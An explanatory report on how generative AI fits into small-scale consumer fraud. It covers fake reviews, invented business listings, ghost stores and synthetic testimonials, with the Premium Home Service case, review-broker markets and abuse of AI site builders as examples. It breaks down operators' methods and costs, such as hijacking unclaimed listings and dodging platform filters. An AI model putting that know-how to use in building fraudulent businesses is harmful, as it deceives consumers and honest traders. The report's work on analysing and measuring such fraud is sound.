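# AI-generated reviews, listings and storefronts in small-scale consumer fraud

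## What is fabricated business credibility?

Fabricated business credibility is a form of consumer deception in which a seller invents signs that a business exists, is established and satisfies its customers. The signs can be star ratings, written reviews, a street address, photographs of the owners or a filmed endorsement. Fraudsters faked all of these before generative AI, software that produces text, images and video from a short written request, and they could buy much of the material from others. Generative AI has made the material cheaper and quicker to produce. It is harder to say whether it has also made the frauds much easier for someone with little skill.

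### A shopper and an unknown seller

In *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, an investigation for the British consumer organisation Which?, Walsh describes a shopper, Heather Harris, who saw a linen blouse in a Facebook advert. The seller appeared to be a boutique whose owners, Sylvia and Grace, had dreamed of opening a clothes shop since childhood. Pleased to be buying from a small British business, Harris paid £120 for two blouses in different sizes. She looked up the shop on the customer review site Trustpilot only after the tracking details showed a parcel on its way from China. Weeks later she received poor-quality tops that did not match the pictures.

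Harris could not feel the cloth or visit the shop. The seller knew what would be in the parcel and she did not, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, treats customer reviews as a partial remedy for it. Shoppers can also judge a shop by its star rating, address, phone number and photographs, the polish of its site, and the happy customers in its adverts. Each of these is useful only while an honest seller can produce it more easily than a dishonest one.

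YouGov, a polling company, asked 2,119 adults in Great Britain in December 2025 how they judge an online store they do not know. Of these, 72% said they look for secure payment options, such as PayPal or credit card protection, and 71% check reviews or ratings. Fewer look for contact details or a physical address (45%) or an active social media presence (23%). These answers are self-reported, and Harris's case suggests that buyers may check after they pay. Secure payment tells buyers little about the seller but may let them recover their money, as Harris did through the bank. For reviews, 61% said they use independent sites such as Trustpilot, and 26% rely on the seller's own website, where the seller controls what appears.

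### Four kinds of fabrication

A review is fake if it misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The US rule on fake reviews applies a similar test. Sellers can display any rating they like on their own websites. Several of the sites Walsh examined showed 4.7 or 4.8 stars from thousands of reviews, beside a review-site link that led nowhere.

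On a platform that calculates the rating itself, a seller who wants a better rating has to outweigh genuine reviews with fake ones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleges that a Chicago company called Premium Home Service posted invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews. If the rating is a plain average and *g* genuine reviews average *a* stars, reaching an overall rating of *t* takes *g* × (*t* − *a*) / (5 − *t*) fake five-star reviews. Ten one-star complaints take 30 fakes to reach 4.0 and 90 to reach 4.6. Because the last few tenths of a star take the most fakes, text that is easy to generate ought to help, although each fake review also needs an account to post it.

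A business listing is a profile on a map, search engine or marketplace that gives a firm's name, address, phone number and rating. In a false listing, some or all of these details are made up. According to the complaint, Premium Home Service created thousands of profiles for home-repair companies that did not exist, using invented addresses or those of unrelated people. Customers who dialled a local number reached staff elsewhere, some of them in the Philippines.

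A fabricated storefront is an online shop whose website, pictures and history present a business that does not exist. *George's Caps*, a November 2026 alert from the American watchdog Truth in Advertising, examined a hat shop whose 78-year-old owner was supposedly retiring after 38 years. AI image detectors classed the pictures of George, several customers and the shop itself as machine-made. Such detectors make mistakes, but the shop window also contained garbled lettering, and the advert's sound did not match its picture. The website was registered only in February 2026. An old shop can open a new website, so the date alone would prove little, but it is stronger evidence when the owner does not appear to exist.

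A testimonial is an endorsement that a business presents in its own advertising, as text, image or video. Unlike a review, it is published by the seller, who chooses the customer, the wording and the timing. In *5 ways AI is being misused to fuel online shopping scams*, Which? describes two ways to fake a video testimonial. Scammers may take a real person's clip from social media, add pictures of the product and lay a new voice over it. With more sophisticated software, they can create a speaker who never existed.

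### The frauds behind the fakes

A fake shop takes payment and sends nothing, or sends a worthless substitute. Some operators also want the card details, which they can misuse. They can also sell them, according to *Fake online stores look real, rank high, and trap unsuspecting buyers* (Help Net Security). *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake shop that impersonated the supermarket chain ALDI. Shoppers who searched Google for a television on wheels saw a sponsored advert for it at the top of the results. Clicking the advert led, after about a second, to the fake shop at a throwaway address. The site showed false scarcity counters and a "Trusted Store" badge with four certifications and no issuer. The real ALDI in Australia did not sell such a television.

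Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites to test how AI shopping agents behave on them. On many such sites, the fraud becomes apparent only after payment, which made the test harder to build and is also a problem for human shoppers. About half of the sites they collected displayed the fraudulent claim or condition, at least in part, and the researchers had to add it to the rest. Some of those sites probably lacked it because the copies were incomplete, since archived pages often have no checkout. Even so, a buyer deciding whether to pay may have only the signs of credibility to judge.

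A ghost store's seller poses as a local boutique and ships cheap goods from elsewhere. Walsh tried to order eight items from six suspect shops. Two of the purchases had payment problems, and the other four shops sent clothes from China, none of which matched the pictures or descriptions. A "knitted" cardigan was polyester with a knitting pattern printed on it. The clothes cost £200, and what looked like the same items cost less than £40 in total on online marketplaces. One of the shops, Ivy Luna, told Which? that it was a legitimate business with a fulfilment partner in China.

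That defence is partly right, because the delivery method is lawful and common. A dropshipper sells goods without stocking them and passes each order to a supplier, who posts it. *The Dark Side of E-Commerce* (Arunasalam, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes dropshippers as middlemen and distinguishes the permitted model from its abuse. A ghost store deceives through false claims about the business and its goods. Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, alleges in its notice *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* that four websites falsely claimed to be local, to be closing down and to sell high-quality clothing and footwear.

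An invented backstory lets a seller charge more. *Visual investigation*, a report for ABC News (US) by Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), found resellers posing as struggling small businesses to charge a premium for lower-quality goods. The couple behind C'est La Vie had supposedly traded for 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter. BBC News reported in *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* that experts judged the couple's portrait to be AI-generated and that customers received cheap goods from warehouses in east Asia.

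Fake listings for local tradesmen offer home visits rather than shipped goods. A customer searches for a nearby plumber or garage-door repairer, picks a well-rated listing and calls. She may never see a website, so she relies almost entirely on the listing and its reviews. The complaint in the Premium Home Service case alleges that many customers waited for a technician who never came, and that others got unlicensed or unqualified workers whose repairs were poor and at times dangerous.

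Other sellers have a real product, or a practice with real premises, and falsify only the ratings. Osborne describes vendors who recruit reviewers through Facebook with free products or commissions, and mentions reports of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews. A review broker, a person or firm that sells fake reviews or recruits people to write them, often arranges the exchange. The buyer gets the item pictured, but its quality is lower than the ratings suggested, and honest competitors lose the sale. Checking the address or searching for the photograph elsewhere would turn up nothing wrong.

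### "Written by AI" does not mean "fake"

A language model can write an honest review. In December 2024, ABC News reported in *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* that some non-native English speakers use AI tools to get the language of their reviews right. Whether a person or a language model writes a review, the experience it describes can be true or false.

| | The experience is true | The experience is false |
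|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | A customer types that her "knitted" cardigan was printed polyester. | A recruit from a Facebook group praises a phone charger she has never plugged in, and keeps it as payment. |
| A model wrote the text | A diner with shaky English tells a model what he ate and liked, and posts the paragraph it returns. | A garage-door firm asks a model for fifty thank-you notes from customers it never had. |

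An AI-generated review is one that a model wrote, and it is a fake review only in the lower right-hand cell of the table. An AI-assisted review, which a real customer drafts or polishes with a model, belongs in the lower left. Some reviews don't fit neatly into either cell. For example, a customer who found a meal acceptable but posts a model's rapturous review of it has misreported her experience to some degree.

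Whether a review misleads the shopper depends on its column in the table, but an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, can sort reviews only by row. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge. Some of them may well have eaten at the restaurants, and analyzing the wording can't show whether they did. A detector also won't catch the recruit with the charger.

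At the time of the ABC News report, Amazon and Trustpilot said they would accept AI-assisted reviews that reflected a genuine experience, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text. The diner in the table could therefore post his paragraph on Trustpilot, but posting it on Yelp would break its guidelines. A seller can also deceive with an authentic photograph. For example, the ACCC warns that ghost stores may take product images from other websites.

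### Uplift, and what to measure it against

Existing scam tooling means the templates, kits, brokers and hired labour that fraudsters could already buy or copy without generative AI. Uplift is how much more a fraudster can achieve with generative AI than with that tooling alone.

Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a survey of the conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has kept the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI for real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions. The sense that suits fraud comes from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which defines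 harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison earlier, calling it marginal risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, *U*, which is a person's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. The person without AI still has search engines, documentation and the other usual resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice with a website template and a review broker can put up four convincing shops a month, and six with a language model as well. *U* is then 6 / 4, or 1.5. If the baseline is instead a novice who has no template, broker or instructions and puts up no shops, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio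 as a flag for a wholly new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In this example, the novice with AI puts up six shops a month in both comparisons, and the ratio becomes infinite because the second baseline leaves out the template and the broker.

*The Dark Side of E-Commerce* reports that web searches found forums, instructional material and software that abusive dropshippers were using. In Walsh's investigation, 11 of the 20 suspect sites ran on Shopify, an ordinary commercial shop builder.

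Even a careful study can compare AI with something weaker than a fraudster's real alternatives. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) graded how well AI models gather information for would-be criminals on a scale of one to six, where two means no better than basic search results. Search results are a better baseline than nothing, but that baseline leaves out brokers, who will supply fifty reviews and the accounts to post them from. The paper's scenarios were romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft, which rely on different materials from a fake shop.

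The ratio also depends on what is counted. A model might let a person write fifty times as many reviews in an hour without increasing his takings, if he lacks accounts to post from or buyers to click on his adverts. *Principles and Guidelines* warns against outcomes such as speed, which are easy to score but may not measure the ability in question. For small-scale fraud, money taken, cost per shop and how long a site stays online would all be better measures than the number of words produced.

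### Modest sums, many buyers

The typical operator here is one person or a small firm taking modest sums from many consumers. Walsh notes that the profit on each order is modest but adds up if enough people are deceived. By contrast, Mai and colleagues cite UK figures showing average losses of over £10,000 from CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money. Harris paid £120. When she complained, the sellers offered her 15% back "as a gesture of goodwill", then 50%, and finally a returns address in China. She spent £27 on postage, and the parcel came back five months later without having cleared customs.

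Premium Home Service, with thousands of alleged listings, is near the upper limit of what counts as small. Outsiders often cannot tell how big an operator is. A shop called Avery & Rose had posted more than 2,500 sponsored adverts on Meta's platforms since July 2025, against 170 for a genuine boutique over the same period, yet Walsh found no record of it at Companies House, the UK's register of companies. The ACCC observes that ghost stores tend to close and reopen under new names, so ten supposed family boutiques that claim to be closing down may be run by ten people or by one.

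## How were fake businesses built before generative AI?

Premium Home Service, a Chicago home-repair company, is the best-documented case of one operator posing as thousands of local firms. The US Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued the company and its owner, Yosef Bernath, on 11 May 2026, after a referral from the FTC, and Minnesota sued them separately the same day. The federal filing, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), contains allegations rather than findings, and the FTC lists the case as pending.

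According to *Phantom Fixers*, an investigation by the Minnesota television station KARE 11, the company's lawyer told a judge in an earlier case that his clients were doing "absolutely nothing illegal" and were just "very good in understanding how to be listed high on Google". The judge ordered the company to stop impersonating the roofing firm that had brought the case.

### One company, thousands of local firms

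The federal and Illinois lawyers allege that the company began by making up names, most of which it never registered. It built them from words people type into search engines, such as "plumbing" or "garage door repair", and sometimes added the name of a town. KARE 11 found one listing called Cottage Grove Plumbing Heating Air Conditioning Electrical Water Heater Repair & Duct Cleaning LLC. The name is awkwardly long, but it matches many searches.

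Each fake business then needed an address near the customer, because a search for an electrician "near me" favours firms close by. Horton Electrical Service, in Sugar Land, Texas, allegedly used the address of a doughnut shop, and Adani Electrical Services that of a wine bar. Mason Heating & Air Conditioning was supposedly at the fountain in the town square of Woodstock, Illinois. Such listings could still look ordinary. In February 2024, a Google search for a heating contractor in Buffalo Grove, Illinois, showed Levine Heating and Cooling, an invented business, with 4.7 stars from 14 reviews and "5+ years in business".

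According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Complaint*, the listings used over 7,600 local phone numbers in more than 250 area codes. A much smaller staff, mostly overseas, answered the calls. The *Complaint* states that agents knew which firm to impersonate from the number the customer had dialled, so an agent in the Philippines could pick up as J&R Heating and Cooling. A former manager of the Philippine call centre told KARE 11 that it belonged to an outside contractor, that Premium Home Service was its only client, and that more than 90 agents took the calls.

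Estimates of the number of listings differ. The complaint refers to "thousands" of profiles since at least 2018, while the Department of Justice's announcement of the suit put the figure at over 15,000 on Google alone. Company data that the former manager gave to KARE 11 showed more than 7,000 listings and nearly 16,000 phone numbers, about twice as many phone numbers as in the complaint. Some of the difference may depend on when each count was made, because listings are added and removed over time.

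On the phone, the agent offered to send a technician, usually within a three-hour window that day. The lawyers allege that in many cases the agent did not know whether anyone was available. The visit cost $49 to $149, not including the repair. For about the same price, a customer could buy an annual membership that supposedly waived the fee for later visits, and the agent typically took card details for it during the call. According to Minnesota, the company looked for a local contractor only after taking those details. One Washington customer paid $149 for a membership and a same-day visit. A man came the next day, "tinkered" with her heat pump, advised her to call the original installer and tried to charge her another $99.

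The lawyers allege that the company deceived well over 100,000 consumers in this way and took tens of millions of dollars. That is about 13 customers per phone number over several years. The estimate is rough because the counts of customers and phone numbers are both minimums, but it suggests that a single listing was worth little and that the scheme depended on being able to make thousands of them.

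The company probably had income beyond the call-out fees. KARE 11's data showed that it took in more than $79 million between 2018 and 2023. At least $6 million of that came from Minnesota, where at least 10,000 people had dealt with the company. That is about $600 per Minnesota customer, four times the top fee in the complaint. One man told the station that he agreed to a $169 subscription and the company charged his card $1,700.

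A customer thought he was hiring Arney Plumbing, a real business. KARE 11 reported that someone had changed the phone number on the plumber's Google listing but left his photographs and five-star reviews in place, including one by the station's reporter, who had once hired him. The station traced the resulting card charges to Premium Home Service. A computer forensics specialist explained that scammers look for firms that have never claimed their listing, because anyone can then claim to be the owner and edit the details. This method needs no invented reviews. The plumber's billable hours fell from 60 a week to about four, and he eventually closed the business.

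### Where the reviews came from

Invented firms had no genuine reputation to steal, so they needed fake reviews. Around January 2024, a reviewer called "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical contractors in cities across the United States. The complaint alleges that Premium Home Service had invented all 29, and that its customer database contained no Lance Smith. The reviews were nearly identical. Three of those quoted called the team "highly skilled" and praised its "expertise and professionalism", differing mainly in the firm's name and a few adjectives. One supposed owner's reply thanked "James" instead of Lance.

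Some reviews also included photographs of the supposed customers. Those of "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", who reviewed Adani Electrical Services, allegedly showed a professor in North Carolina and a former executive in Virginia. The Department of Justice says such pictures came from staff directories on unrelated websites.

The accounts used to post reviews also showed signs of fraud. Quakertown Vent and Duct Cleaning Co, supposedly in Pennsylvania, had 42 reviews in December 2023. Sixteen came from accounts with email addresses in Peru, Thailand or Kenya, and elsewhere the lawyers found groups of ten accounts registered at a single foreign university. The company's own app had 142 reviews on Google's app store, including 61 five-star reviews from accounts apparently created in the same month. Twelve of those accounts shared one internet address. It is harder for an operator to find a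 separate, plausible account for each review than to vary the wording.

The complaint alleges that Bernath and his family wrote some of the reviews. The company admits that it used third parties, including search engine optimisation firms (which help pages rank highly in search results), to write, change or remove Google reviews. It also admits knowing that some of those reviews were "not legitimately produced by customers". The lawyers say the fake reviews continued after the FTC formally demanded information from the company in February 2024.

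A language model may have written the reviews, but neither the federal complaint nor the factual part of Minnesota's alleges any use of AI. The dates allow for it, since January 2024 was more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reviews are also fluent but vague, like model prose. A chatbot could easily have written "From troubleshooting to repairs, they showed expertise and professionalism", but the sentence could just as easily come from a template with a gap for the firm's name. Another reviewer, "katie bug", praised "a heating and furnace repair service" without naming it, so the same text would have suited any heating firm. The thanks to "James" also look like stock text that someone pasted under the wrong review.

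Accounts were reviewing implausible combinations of businesses before generative AI. Price (2021), a librarian, summarised an investigation of Google reviews by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Of 71 people who had reviewed a pizzeria in downtown Toronto, 50 had also reviewed the same lawn-care company, and 20 said they had bought a wig from the same suburban shop.

The listings and the call centre are easier to date than the text. The alleged scheme goes back to at least 2018, and most of the receipts in KARE 11's data are from before ChatGPT existed. It is unclear whether a person or AI wrote the January 2024 reviews, but by then the company had been finding customers for about five years.

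### What a five-star review costs

Sellers who could not get enough reviews from relatives could hire reviewers. The most detailed study of that market is *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020). From October 2019 to June 2020, the study's research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 of the products those sellers wanted reviewed.

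In a typical deal, the seller posted a picture of the product in the group, and an interested shopper replied by private message. The seller gave the shopper search terms for finding the item, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The shopper bought it with their own money, waited, and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. Because the shopper had actually bought the product, Amazon marked the review as a "Verified Purchase".

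About 15% of the products also came with a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15. The Hustle's *5-star phonies* describes a seller in Guangzhou who promised a refund and $10 for praising a phone charger that already had 3,971 five-star reviews.

A fake review costs the seller less than the refund suggests. Amazon has already paid the seller the item's price minus a fee, so after refunding the reviewer, the seller has lost only the fee, the item and any commission. The average price in the sample was $33. Assuming, purely for illustration, that an item at that price costs $10 to make and deliver and that Amazon keeps $5, each review costs the seller about $15, or $21 with an average commission. The 30 fakes needed to lift ten one-star ratings to an average of 4.0 would cost between $450 and $640. According to He and colleagues, the product accounts for most of the expense.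 The reviewer writes the text as part of the deal, so it adds no cost.

Sellers paid more for a reviewer's account and history than for her writing. They accepted only people in the United States who had an American Amazon account and a record of past reviews, since Amazon was more likely to filter out posts by bots or by low-paid foreign workers with poor English. Google reviews don't require a purchase, which removes the largest cost and may explain why the Quakertown firm's reviews could come from accounts in Thailand and Kenya. Which? also found Facebook groups that openly traded five-star Google reviews.

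The market for fake reviews was large. From March to October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members and 568 review requests per group. That is about 13,000 requests a day, although sellers often repeated their posts. Which? (2020) counted at least 82,000 posts in a month in the groups it watched. Most of the buyers were established sellers. When He and colleagues first saw them recruiting reviewers, their products had an average rating of 4.4 stars, and only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on sale. Sales rose in the weeks after recruitment began.

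Brokers and agents connected sellers with reviewers. Several agents who contacted Which? (2022) sent the same opening message, offering free products in Britain, the United States, France, Canada and Germany. Which? inferred that they had the same boss or were one person with several profiles. The agents refunded a purchase only after a glowing review appeared, so the shopper risked not being repaid, and the agent could refuse to pay for a lukewarm review.

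Platforms have tried to shut down this market. Facebook deleted groups, but He and colleagues saw new ones replace them. When Facebook began looking for telltale words, administrators told members to avoid them, and sellers wrote "revie-ws" and "r*fund". Amazon told Which? that it had sued more than 10,000 group administrators in one year. Yet Osborne, writing in October 2026, found that brokers, including specialised websites that coordinate individual reviewers or bots, were still keeping pace with detection.

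Some sellers of fake reviews still appear to pay people to post them, even though AI can write the text for free. In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleged that one man, Julian Tung Yan Kai, had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), his service combined AI-generated reviews with reviewers hired through the messaging app Telegram, and included a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings.

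### Fake shops in bulk

A fake shop needs web pages, a steady supply of new web addresses and a stream of visitors. In Japan, organised groups have automated much of this work. Fake shops can operate without call staff or contractors because they don't have to deliver anything.

Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Black-Hat SEO Based Fake E-Commerce Scam Groups*, studied 692,865 fake shopping sites on 105,286 domains, which the Japan Cybercrime Control Center had collected between May 2022 and December 2024. To attract shoppers, the operators hacked other people's websites and installed malware that gave search engines a list of made-up product pages. The search engines indexed those pages as part of the hacked site, but a shopper who clicked a result was sent to the fake shop. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 99.8% of such hacked sites redirected only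 visitors who arrived from a search engine, so an owner who typed in the site's address would see nothing wrong.

To work out how many groups were responsible, the researchers linked shops that shared a contact email address, an account with the visitor-counting service 51.la, or a private server running the analytics program Matomo. A computer program started from one shop and added every shop that shared one of these items, then every shop linked to those, until it found no more. This produced 1,118 clusters, of which eight large ones contained 84% of the sites. The researchers then split the large clusters wherever a single shared item connected two halves, set aside the small pieces, and arrived at 17 groups.

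The count of seventeen groups is an estimate. If a supplier sold ready-made shops with the same analytics account built in, its customers would look like one group. An operator who used separate email addresses and accounts for different batches of shops would look like several. The researchers assumed that separate operators would not share a Matomo server, which seems likely but is hard to check.

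The largest group had 206,886 sites on 16,314 domains, an average of more than 200 new sites a day for over two and a half years, which is too fast for anyone to have designed them by hand. The second largest group was active throughout the period, so it was already operating six months before ChatGPT's release. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Karasawa, Takeshige and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on fake shops that reuse product information from genuine ones. The paper also reports that fake shops were still reaching Japanese shoppers through manipulated search results in 2026, often with phrases such as "official", "in stock" and "deep discount".

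Shimamura and colleagues do not say how many orders the shops took, but they connect the shops to losses. In February 2025 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency warned of shops that took an order, told the buyer the item was out of stock and offered a refund through a payment app. The refund code instead sent the buyer's money to the fraudster, so a shop that cost almost nothing to produce could take money from the same buyer twice. The agency put the damage at over 680 million yen in about 5,500 cases, or roughly 124,000 yen each. The researchers traced two of the four sites it named to each of the two largest groups.

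### Parts, suppliers and prices

A fraudster could obtain every component of these schemes without a language model. Only the price of reviews is well documented. The court filings against Premium Home Service identify most of what the company used, but not what it paid. Fraudsters often got text and pictures for free by copying them, reusing them or receiving them along with something else. Phone lines, staff, reviewers' purchases and hacked websites took money or effort.

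| Component | Who supplied it | What it cost the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Firm names, addresses and Google listings | Premium Home Service itself, allegedly | Google charges nothing for a listing |
| Local phone numbers and advertising | Outside sellers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026) | Unknown |
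| People to answer the phone | A contractor in the Philippines with upward of 90 agents, according to KARE 11 | Unknown, but a continuing wage bill |
| Google reviews | Search optimisation firms, relatives and others, according to the FTC | Unknown |
| Verified Amazon reviews | Shoppers recruited in Facebook groups | A refund of the item, $33 on average, and for about 15% of products a commission averaging $6.24, according to He and colleagues |
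| Reviewers' photographs | Staff directories on unrelated websites, according to the Department of Justice | Nothing beyond the copying |
| An established firm's reputation | The firm's own Google listing, with the phone number changed | Little, if the owner had never claimed the listing |
| Product details for a fake shop | Genuine shops | Nothing beyond the copying |
| Visitors to a fake shop | Hacked websites that redirected search traffic, according to Shimamura and colleagues | Unknown |

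## Which parts of the work can generative AI do?

Generative AI can make nearly everything a shopper sees of a fake business, including the website, pictures, reviews and the people who recommend the goods. It helps the operator much less with getting accounts to post from, attracting visitors, taking payments and finding somewhere to put the money.

| Step | What generative AI can supply | What the operator still needs |
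|---|---|---|
| Open a shop website | Page design, shopping cart, text in several languages | A web address of its own, if the shop is to look established |
| Fill it with goods | Descriptions, and pictures of products that may not exist | Something to post to the buyer, if it is a ghost store |
| Create a business listing | A name, a description and a company history | A location near the customer and a local phone number |
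| Add reviews | Wording for any number of customers | Accounts to post from and, for a verified Amazon review, a purchase |
| Show happy customers | Faces, voices and scripts | People to watch the video |
| Answer queries | Written replies | Contractors, if customers expect a visit |
| Attract visitors | Adverts and short videos | An advertising budget, hacked websites or a following |
| Take and keep the money | A payment form | A payment processor and a bank account |
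| Stay online | Replacement pages | New addresses and accounts |

### Building the shop

AI site builders turn a written description into a working website, and many of them host it too. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025), a study for the security company Gen, describes builders that can recreate a whole site from a screenshot, including the shopping cart, and translate it into other languages. The researchers used free versions to make convincing imitations of well-known brands, but these were only designs. A working scam site also needs a way to collect what visitors type, and builders often reserve such functions for paying customers, at prices from 50 cents to $500 a month.

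The best-documented abuse involves Lovable, a popular AI website builder with a free tier. In April 2025, the security firm Guardio warned that Lovable had readily produced working scam pages in a test, according to SC Media. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reports that the email security company had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links every month since February 2025. Many led to phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or card details. In one campaign that June, nearly 3,500 messages impersonated the delivery company UPS and sent people to a page that asked for their card details. Free Lovable projects were public, so anyone could copy that page and change the brand.

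Lovable deleted the UPS page after Proofpoint reported it, and removed a separate group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. In July 2025 it began checking users' requests as they typed them and scanning published sites daily. Guardio says its detection engine now also checks new Lovable sites.

Abuse of other builders has grown too. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* describes one platform whose monthly abuse reports rose from fewer than 250 in January 2025 to more than 4,000 by October. Attacks using a second platform rose from roughly 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Netcraft, which sells takedown services, found that some builders ask new users only for an email address. It argues that such builders are now a better deal than phishing kits, the ready-made templates that criminals rent by the month, because a kit costs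 money and leaves a payment trail.

The figures here mostly describe phishing, and a phishing page is simpler than a shop. Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious AI-built sites between January and August 2025. Nearly half were phishing pages and about a quarter were cryptocurrency scams. Fake shops were in the remainder, and Rubín and colleagues show one that imitated Amazon. PYMNTS's *Scammers Employ AI to Build Fake Versions of Real Websites* reports a Netcraft estimate of close to 100,000 domains made with AI tools. Those sites impersonated 194 brands and made up 6% to 7% of phishing.

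The counts are also rough, because investigators often recognise an AI-built site only by its free web address, which includes the builder's name. Netcraft points out that an AI-built site with its own address can look like any other, so the counts miss careful operators. Gen's figure of 140,000 could be too high, because its examples include addresses on Webflow and Squarespace, where people were building sites by hand long before AI. Unless Gen had another way to identify AI-built sites, some of the scams it counted may be handmade.

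Investigators who looked at fake shops found less AI. *Holiday scams* (Bever, 2025) examined the shops that Gen's software was blocking before Christmas. Many ran on ordinary shop platforms such as Shopify. One sold "intelligent reading glasses" and another a "designer wine glass", but they had the same layout and trust badges and nearly the same urgent messages. An operator with a working template can swap in a new product, picture and price, so a template does much the same job here as an AI builder. Bever did not confirm that any of the shops were built with AI. Netcraft's *Inside the 2025 Fake Shop Shift* (2025) mentions only "early signs" of AI-generated text, images and whole sites among that season's fake shops.

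### Writing the listings and reviews

Generative AI can most easily do the writing. SiliconANGLE's *Netcraft highlights growing role of AI models* (2024) shows that Netcraft was already reporting fake stores with machine-written content in November 2024. Tens of thousands of the fake stores Netcraft found that season used SHOPYY, a Chinese shop platform, so the models were adding text to shops built with existing software. Language models also help an operator sell abroad. Trend Micro's *Reimagining Fraud Operations* describes tools that match a real company's tone, avoid spelling mistakes and translate naturally. Map listings are even easier to write, but a language model cannot provide the local phone number and address that go with them.

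Fraudsters were using AI to write reviews by 2023. *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that DoubleVerify, an advertising-fraud company, had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews promoting thousands of malicious apps. The number of apps with such reviews had more than tripled in a year. Some reviews contained the phrase "I am a language model". Most of the rest looked authentic individually, but DoubleVerify found recurring phrases when it compared them in bulk, so making reviews sound like different people takes some care, even with a model. Some app makers generated the reviews themselves, and others paid gig workers to do it. One writing tool, Rytr, offered a review generator, which led to an FTC case.

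Generating the text costs almost nothing. Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A thousand 80-word reviews contain 80,000 words, or about 107,000 tokens. The operator also pays for the instructions in each request. If these run to 150 words, or 200 tokens, a thousand requests add 200,000 tokens, for a total of about 307,000. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table uses three assumed prices instead of any developer's list. It applies the same price to instructions and output, although instructions usually cost less.

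| Assumed price per million tokens | 1,000 reviews, text only | 1,000 reviews, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.11 | $0.31 |
| $10 | $1.07 | $3.07 |
| $50 | $5.33 | $15.33 |

Providers also charge for the hidden text that some models generate when they reason at length before answering, which could multiply the bill several times, though it would still be small.

How much the operator saves depends on who was writing the reviews before. Typing 80,000 words at 40 words a minute takes about 33 hours, so an operator who writes and posts his own reviews saves most of a working week. A seller who already gets the wording from recruited Amazon shoppers saves nothing. At the earlier rough estimate of $15 per recruited review, a thousand reviews would cost $15,000. Even the most expensive text in the table costs about 0.1 per cent of that.

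The operator also needs accounts to post the reviews. If each account reviewed 29 businesses, as "Lance Smith" did, a thousand reviews would take 35 accounts. That number is manageable, but an account that praises 29 electricians in different cities is easy to spot, so an operator who wants a more natural pattern needs many more accounts.

### Pictures of goods

Many operators still steal their pictures rather than generate them. Netcraft found fake shops reusing photographs and banners from official brand websites. Scamwise's *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* (2026) describes Halloween shops that use stolen photographs of costumes and yard decorations. Stolen photographs are free and show real products that people already want.

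Generated pictures are more useful when there are no photos of a real product to steal. Scamwise, a scam-checking service, is watching a newer group of shops that sell seeds for impossible flowers and gadgets that exist only in an AI-rendered video. Shoppers cannot compare prices for these products with other shops. Generated pictures may also be harder to trace. When Which? searched for the portraits of supposed reviewers on one suspicious site, it found the same faces elsewhere online under other names. A newly generated face would have no earlier copies.

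### Synthetic sellers and customers

Generative AI can now create videos of a fake shop owner talking to the camera. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, each with a sad story about a craftsperson who could not sell handmade goods. One account first showed a young boy selling cardigans, then a man with a similar story selling inflatables. The website selling the inflatables also sold the cardigans. The videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. TikTok removed the accounts, YouTube labelled several videos as AI-generated, and Meta said it was investigating.

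This evidence is useful, but there is little of it. Which? picked the accounts because they looked suspicious, and judged them to be AI partly because some of the people appeared too perfect. It did not report ordering anything from these shops. The characters were also presented as sellers, so they were not giving customer testimonials.

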